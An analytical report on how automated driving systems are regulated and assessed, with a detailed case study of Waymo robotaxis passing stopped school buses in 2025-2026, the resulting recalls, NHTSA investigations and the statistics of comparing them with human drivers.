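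Japan's representative told the World Forum that the new rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. Supporters point out that driverless vehicles do very different jobs, so a test designed for lorries on motorways would reveal little about how safely a robotaxi drives near a school. Manufacturers can also tune a system to a published test, and any fixed list omits hazards its writers didn't foresee. AAMVA (2026), the association of North American vehicle licensing officials, supported the draft's emphasis on performance requirements over prescriptive ones.

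It is difficult for an authority to judge a safety argument written by the manufacturer it regulates, because the manufacturer knows the software far better and chooses the model of a careful driver, the scenarios and most of the evidence. With a fixed test, the authority can at least repeat the same procedure for every manufacturer and compare the results.

Confirmatory tests provide only limited evidence that an ADS is safe. If an assessor runs 100 random scenarios and the ADS passes them all, the assessor can rule out only failure rates above about 3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence (the rule of three). The tests are more useful for checking whether the safety case is reliable. Suppose 5 per cent of its claims rest on faulty evidence. An assessor who traces 20 random claims back to the original data has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty claim, and one who traces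 60 has a 95 per cent chance. This assumes that the assessor recognises faulty evidence, which takes time and expertise.

A British paper from September 2026 lists requirements in R185 that have no matching assessment instructions, and assessment instructions that match no requirement. These mismatches make the assessor's job harder than necessary, and two authorities could reasonably handle them differently.

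Mutual recognition makes such differences matter more, because a manufacturer could apply to the authority that asks the fewest questions and then sell the vehicle in other countries. When Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on authorities' powers also covered countries that receive approved vehicles, the United Kingdom's representative said it covered only the authority granting the approval. The interpretation document should reduce the differences between authorities, and the experts have listed mutual recognition for review.

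Regulators could combine methods by requiring a safety case for the whole system and a short list of compulsory tests for well-known hazards, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked car. Failing one of these tests would be strong evidence of a safety problem, although passing them all wouldn't prove that the car was safe. The EU's 2022 rules already combine tests with an examination of the manufacturer's documents. China's more detailed provisions may make manufacturers easier to compare.

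The International Automobile Federation (FIA), which represents motoring clubs and governs motor sport, regards the UN rules as only a beginning. The UN's expert group has a mandate for another three years, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group expects at least two rounds of amendments. Experts have postponed deciding whether animals count as road users, after some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. Remote assistance and end-to-end systems are more urgent, because companies already use both on public roads.

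## Waymo and the stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for school buses, then drove on while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arms were still out. Waymo corrected the software within eight weeks of the first event it identified, but its cars kept passing stopped buses.

### A change in prediction

Waymo explained the fault to NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. The software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the car predicts what other road users intend to do. After this change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes drove on because its software calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. According to Waymo,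 earlier releases had the same features but didn't cause this behavior.

A label audit would probably not have found the fault. The cars were yielding to the buses, so they had presumably recognised them, and a correct label on a stop arm doesn't specify whether waiting takes priority over getting out of the way.

A stratified test could have caught the fault. If it appeared in 1 per cent of encounters with stopped school buses (an invented figure), a test of 300 varied encounters would have had a 95 per cent chance of showing it at least once. But the test would have had to follow each encounter to the end, because a car that stopped and then left early would have passed a test that checked only whether it yielded.

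Several copies of the new prediction model might all have made the same mistake, so the previous release would have been a more useful second model. Engineers could have run both releases on the same recorded encounters and reviewed every case in which the old software waited and the new software drove on. A simple written rule that the car must not move while the stop arm is out would also have kept the car stopped whenever the software recognised the arm. Waymo's correction is similar in that the car can no longer prioritise clearing the way over waiting for the bus.

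All this is inference from Waymo's short description. The company doesn't list the tests that the August release passed.

### From the first event to the correction

On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo detected this through systematic monitoring of its cars in service, although nobody had issued a citation. The company only later recognised it as the first known case of the fault.

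In October, Waymo's engineers looked into a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send a correction without waiting for the next scheduled release. The cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knows of 12 citations related to the fault, all from the period between 25 September and 14 November.

NHTSA learned of the problem from the press. Its *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened an investigation on 17 October, describes an event in Atlanta, also on 22 September. A Waymo came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and along the other side past the stop arm. This may be the event that Waymo's monitoring found, but the car in NHTSA's account stopped first, while the one Waymo found only slowed to 5 mph. The agency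 reasoned that other such incidents had probably happened already, because Waymo was driving about two million miles a week.

Field monitoring worked well in finding an event that involved no crash or citation, but 38 days passed before the committee decided on a correction. A second reviewer in September might have asked how other cars had behaved at stop arms since the August release, and a program could have searched the logs for that one offence to find out. Waymo could perhaps also have gone back to the previous release while it worked on the correction, although that might have brought back errors the August release had fixed. Waymo doesn't say whether it considered going back.

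The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that the city's public schools had counted six cases since May. At least one therefore seems to predate the August release and must have had another cause.

### The recall

By 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that in one, according to the district, a student had just passed in front of the Waymo and was still crossing the road. The district asked Waymo to stay off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

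Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reports that five of the 19 incidents came after 5 November, by which time Waymo had told the district that software updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence that the updates failed, because some cars didn't receive them until 17 November.

Waymo refused to suspend its service, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its fix sufficient. When the district wrote, Waymo had very little experience on the road to show that the fix worked. At the district's figure of 1.5 violations a week, three school days would pass without a violation about 40 per cent of the time even if the fix had done nothing. Waymo could have tested the fix with less risk to children by keeping away from school buses for a few weeks, but it would have lost much of its daytime business in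 Austin.

Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo on 24 November to ask whether it had paused its service at those times, had a suitable fix, and would file a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka, 2025). Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall eight days later, after looking at figures that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. On the form, Waymo put the share with the defect at 100 per cent, meaning that every car had run the faulty release, not that every car had passed a stopped bus. A bad human driver endangers the children on one route, but this defect could cause the same mistake in any car in Waymo's fleet.

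### Recording buses in a parking lot

In early December, the Austin district offered Waymo school buses and parking lots for collecting data, according to School Transportation News. Staged recordings suit a rare hazard because engineers can place a bus at any angle and distance, film it at dawn or in low sun, and leave the stop arm half extended. Engineers also control the bus's lights, so they can label them as on or off without relying on what a reviewer can make out in the picture.

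However, thousands of frames of the same few buses amount to only a few independent examples. A parking lot also lacks the children, queues and impatient drivers of a real stop. If Waymo is right about the cause, better recognition would not have fixed the fault behind the recall, because the cars drove on after yielding. The recordings would help more with a car that can't tell whether a bus's signals are on.

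### The assistant's answer on 12 January

The NTSB has published a preliminary account of one such case. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear daylight, a school bus stopped to pick up students in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

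The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus. The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

On this account, the August fault doesn't seem to have been the cause, because the car stopped and waited, and left only after a person gave it a wrong answer. The distance between American streets and assistants in the Philippines, which had worried Senator Markey, played no part either. Waymo had passed TÜV SÜD's audit of its remote assistance programme the year before.

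The NTSB has not said why the assistant answered "No". The assistant may have glanced at the strobing lights between flashes, when they were dark. Strobing could also affect the model's training. Someone who labels single frames could correctly mark the lights as off in many pictures of a bus whose signals are active, and a model trained on those labels might then be unsure about a bus like this one. An audit could catch this by checking that the labelling guideline defines "active" over a second or two of video. Nobody has established that either the mistimed glance or the labelling problem occurred in Austin.

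The traffic may also have misled the assistant. Four cars had driven past the bus before the assistant answered, and people often judge a situation by what other drivers do. If the assistant did so, the human drivers' errors contributed to the Waymo's error.

A second assistant might have answered correctly, but might also have misread the same video, so a better check would use different evidence. Lidar may detect the stop arm, a solid object that sticks out from the side of the bus, whether or not the lights are lit at that moment. Waymo could require the car to stay where it is if either the lights or the arm suggest an active signal, whatever the assistant says. The wait would be short at a real bus stop, because the bus soon leaves. If the bus is parked for the day with its arm stuck out, the wait could be much longer, so the car could ask two assistants, several seconds apart.

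### After the correction

On 14 January, another Waymo passed an Austin school bus, this one on a special-needs route. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts the district's total by then at 24, five more than in November.

The Austin figures to mid-January show that the correction didn't end the violations, but not whether it reduced them. There were five in eight weeks, when the old rate of 1.5 a week would have produced 12. But about three of those weeks were probably school holidays. Over five school weeks, the old rate would have produced 7.5 on average, and five or fewer would occur by chance about 24 per cent of the time.

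On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to find out whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* puts the number of vehicles at 2,895. NHTSA wrote in its notice that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. A recall query can lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the correction failed.

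Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the notice, reports that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential. Without the total and the dates, "a majority" is hard to interpret. Suppose there were 100 incidents, 40 in the nine weeks before Waymo finished installing the correction and 60 afterwards. If the 60 were spread over the roughly 35 school weeks up to the query, the weekly number fell by about 60 per cent. If they all happened in the first 12 or so school weeks, up to the end of February, the weekly number rose slightly, but incidents per mile would still have fallen because Waymo's weekly mileage had roughly doubled by then.

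Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. If authorities were still issuing citations as they had the previous autumn, the lack of citations can't be luck. At the earlier rate of twelve in about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week, Waymo should have received about 34 in more than 20 school weeks. But a citation requires somebody to see the violation and act on it, and the event of 22 September led to no citation. Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA's notice lists eight citations from Austin, where the district documented 19 violations by November 2025 alone. A count of violations from Waymo's own logs would be better evidence.

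Nobody has publicly established what caused the later incidents as a group. Some may have come from wrong answers by assistants, some from software that didn't recognise the signals, and some from a correction that missed certain situations. If engineers treat them all as one fault, they may keep fixing the wrong part. An auditor should sort them by cause, then test each cause separately. The NTSB's pending final report may explain at least the January event.

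The query was still open on 20 November, when Waymo announced two further recalls. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that one concerns cars entering closed freeway lanes. The other followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer directing traffic but then temporarily lost sight of the officer. Both recalls involve cars that failed to respond properly to temporary instructions on the road, though neither concerns school buses.

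### Better or worse than human drivers?

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT in December 2025 that the November updates had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers". But the safety expert Philip Koopman has roughly estimated that Waymo does perhaps ten times worse than human drivers on school bus violations.

Waymo also stresses that the fault caused no collisions and that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That is reassuring, but the two school districts had reported only 30 passes by mid-January. By the rule of three, 30 passes without a collision rule out only a risk above about 10 per cent per pass. The real risk is surely much lower, but working sensors can't always prevent a crash. If a child runs out from in front of the bus 5 metres ahead of a car doing 20 mph, and the car takes half a second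 to start braking, it will hit the child at about 19 mph.

Peña also says Waymo has 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but that figure doesn't include illegal passes in which nobody was hurt.

Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers requires the number of times the cars met a stopped school bus, as well as the number of times they illegally passed one. Suppose, using invented figures, that Waymo's cars committed 20 violations and that human drivers pass illegally in 2 per cent of encounters.

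| Waymo's encounters with stopped buses | Share with a violation | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | Ten times worse |
| 1,000 | 2% | The same |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Ten times better |

The same 20 violations could therefore support either Waymo's argument or Koopman's. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of 3 December, NHTSA told Waymo to provide the missing number, which was how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked which software version was running in each incident and when the car had requested remote help. With those answers, the agency could calculate a violation rate for each release and separate the remote assistants' mistakes from the software's.

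The human rate should come from the same places and times as Waymo's. The bus on East Oltorf Street had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms, and a district could use such recordings to count both Waymos and other cars. Reviewers would also have to count the drivers who stopped, leaving out those who were blocked by a stopped car. Per-mile figures would be misleading, since a robotaxi that works in a city all day may meet far more or far fewer school buses per mile than a commuter does.

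The sample needn't be very large. If human drivers do pass a stopped bus in 2 per cent of encounters, 150 random encounters without a violation would be enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a Waymo release does better. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 encounters without a violation. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week may well meet 3,000 stopped buses within one school term.

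Doing better than the average driver is a low standard here. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were ordinary passenger cars, and a competent and careful driver would not have followed them. For each software release, Waymo could publish its encounters with stopped school buses and its violations, checked against the buses' cameras, without revealing anything about how the software works.
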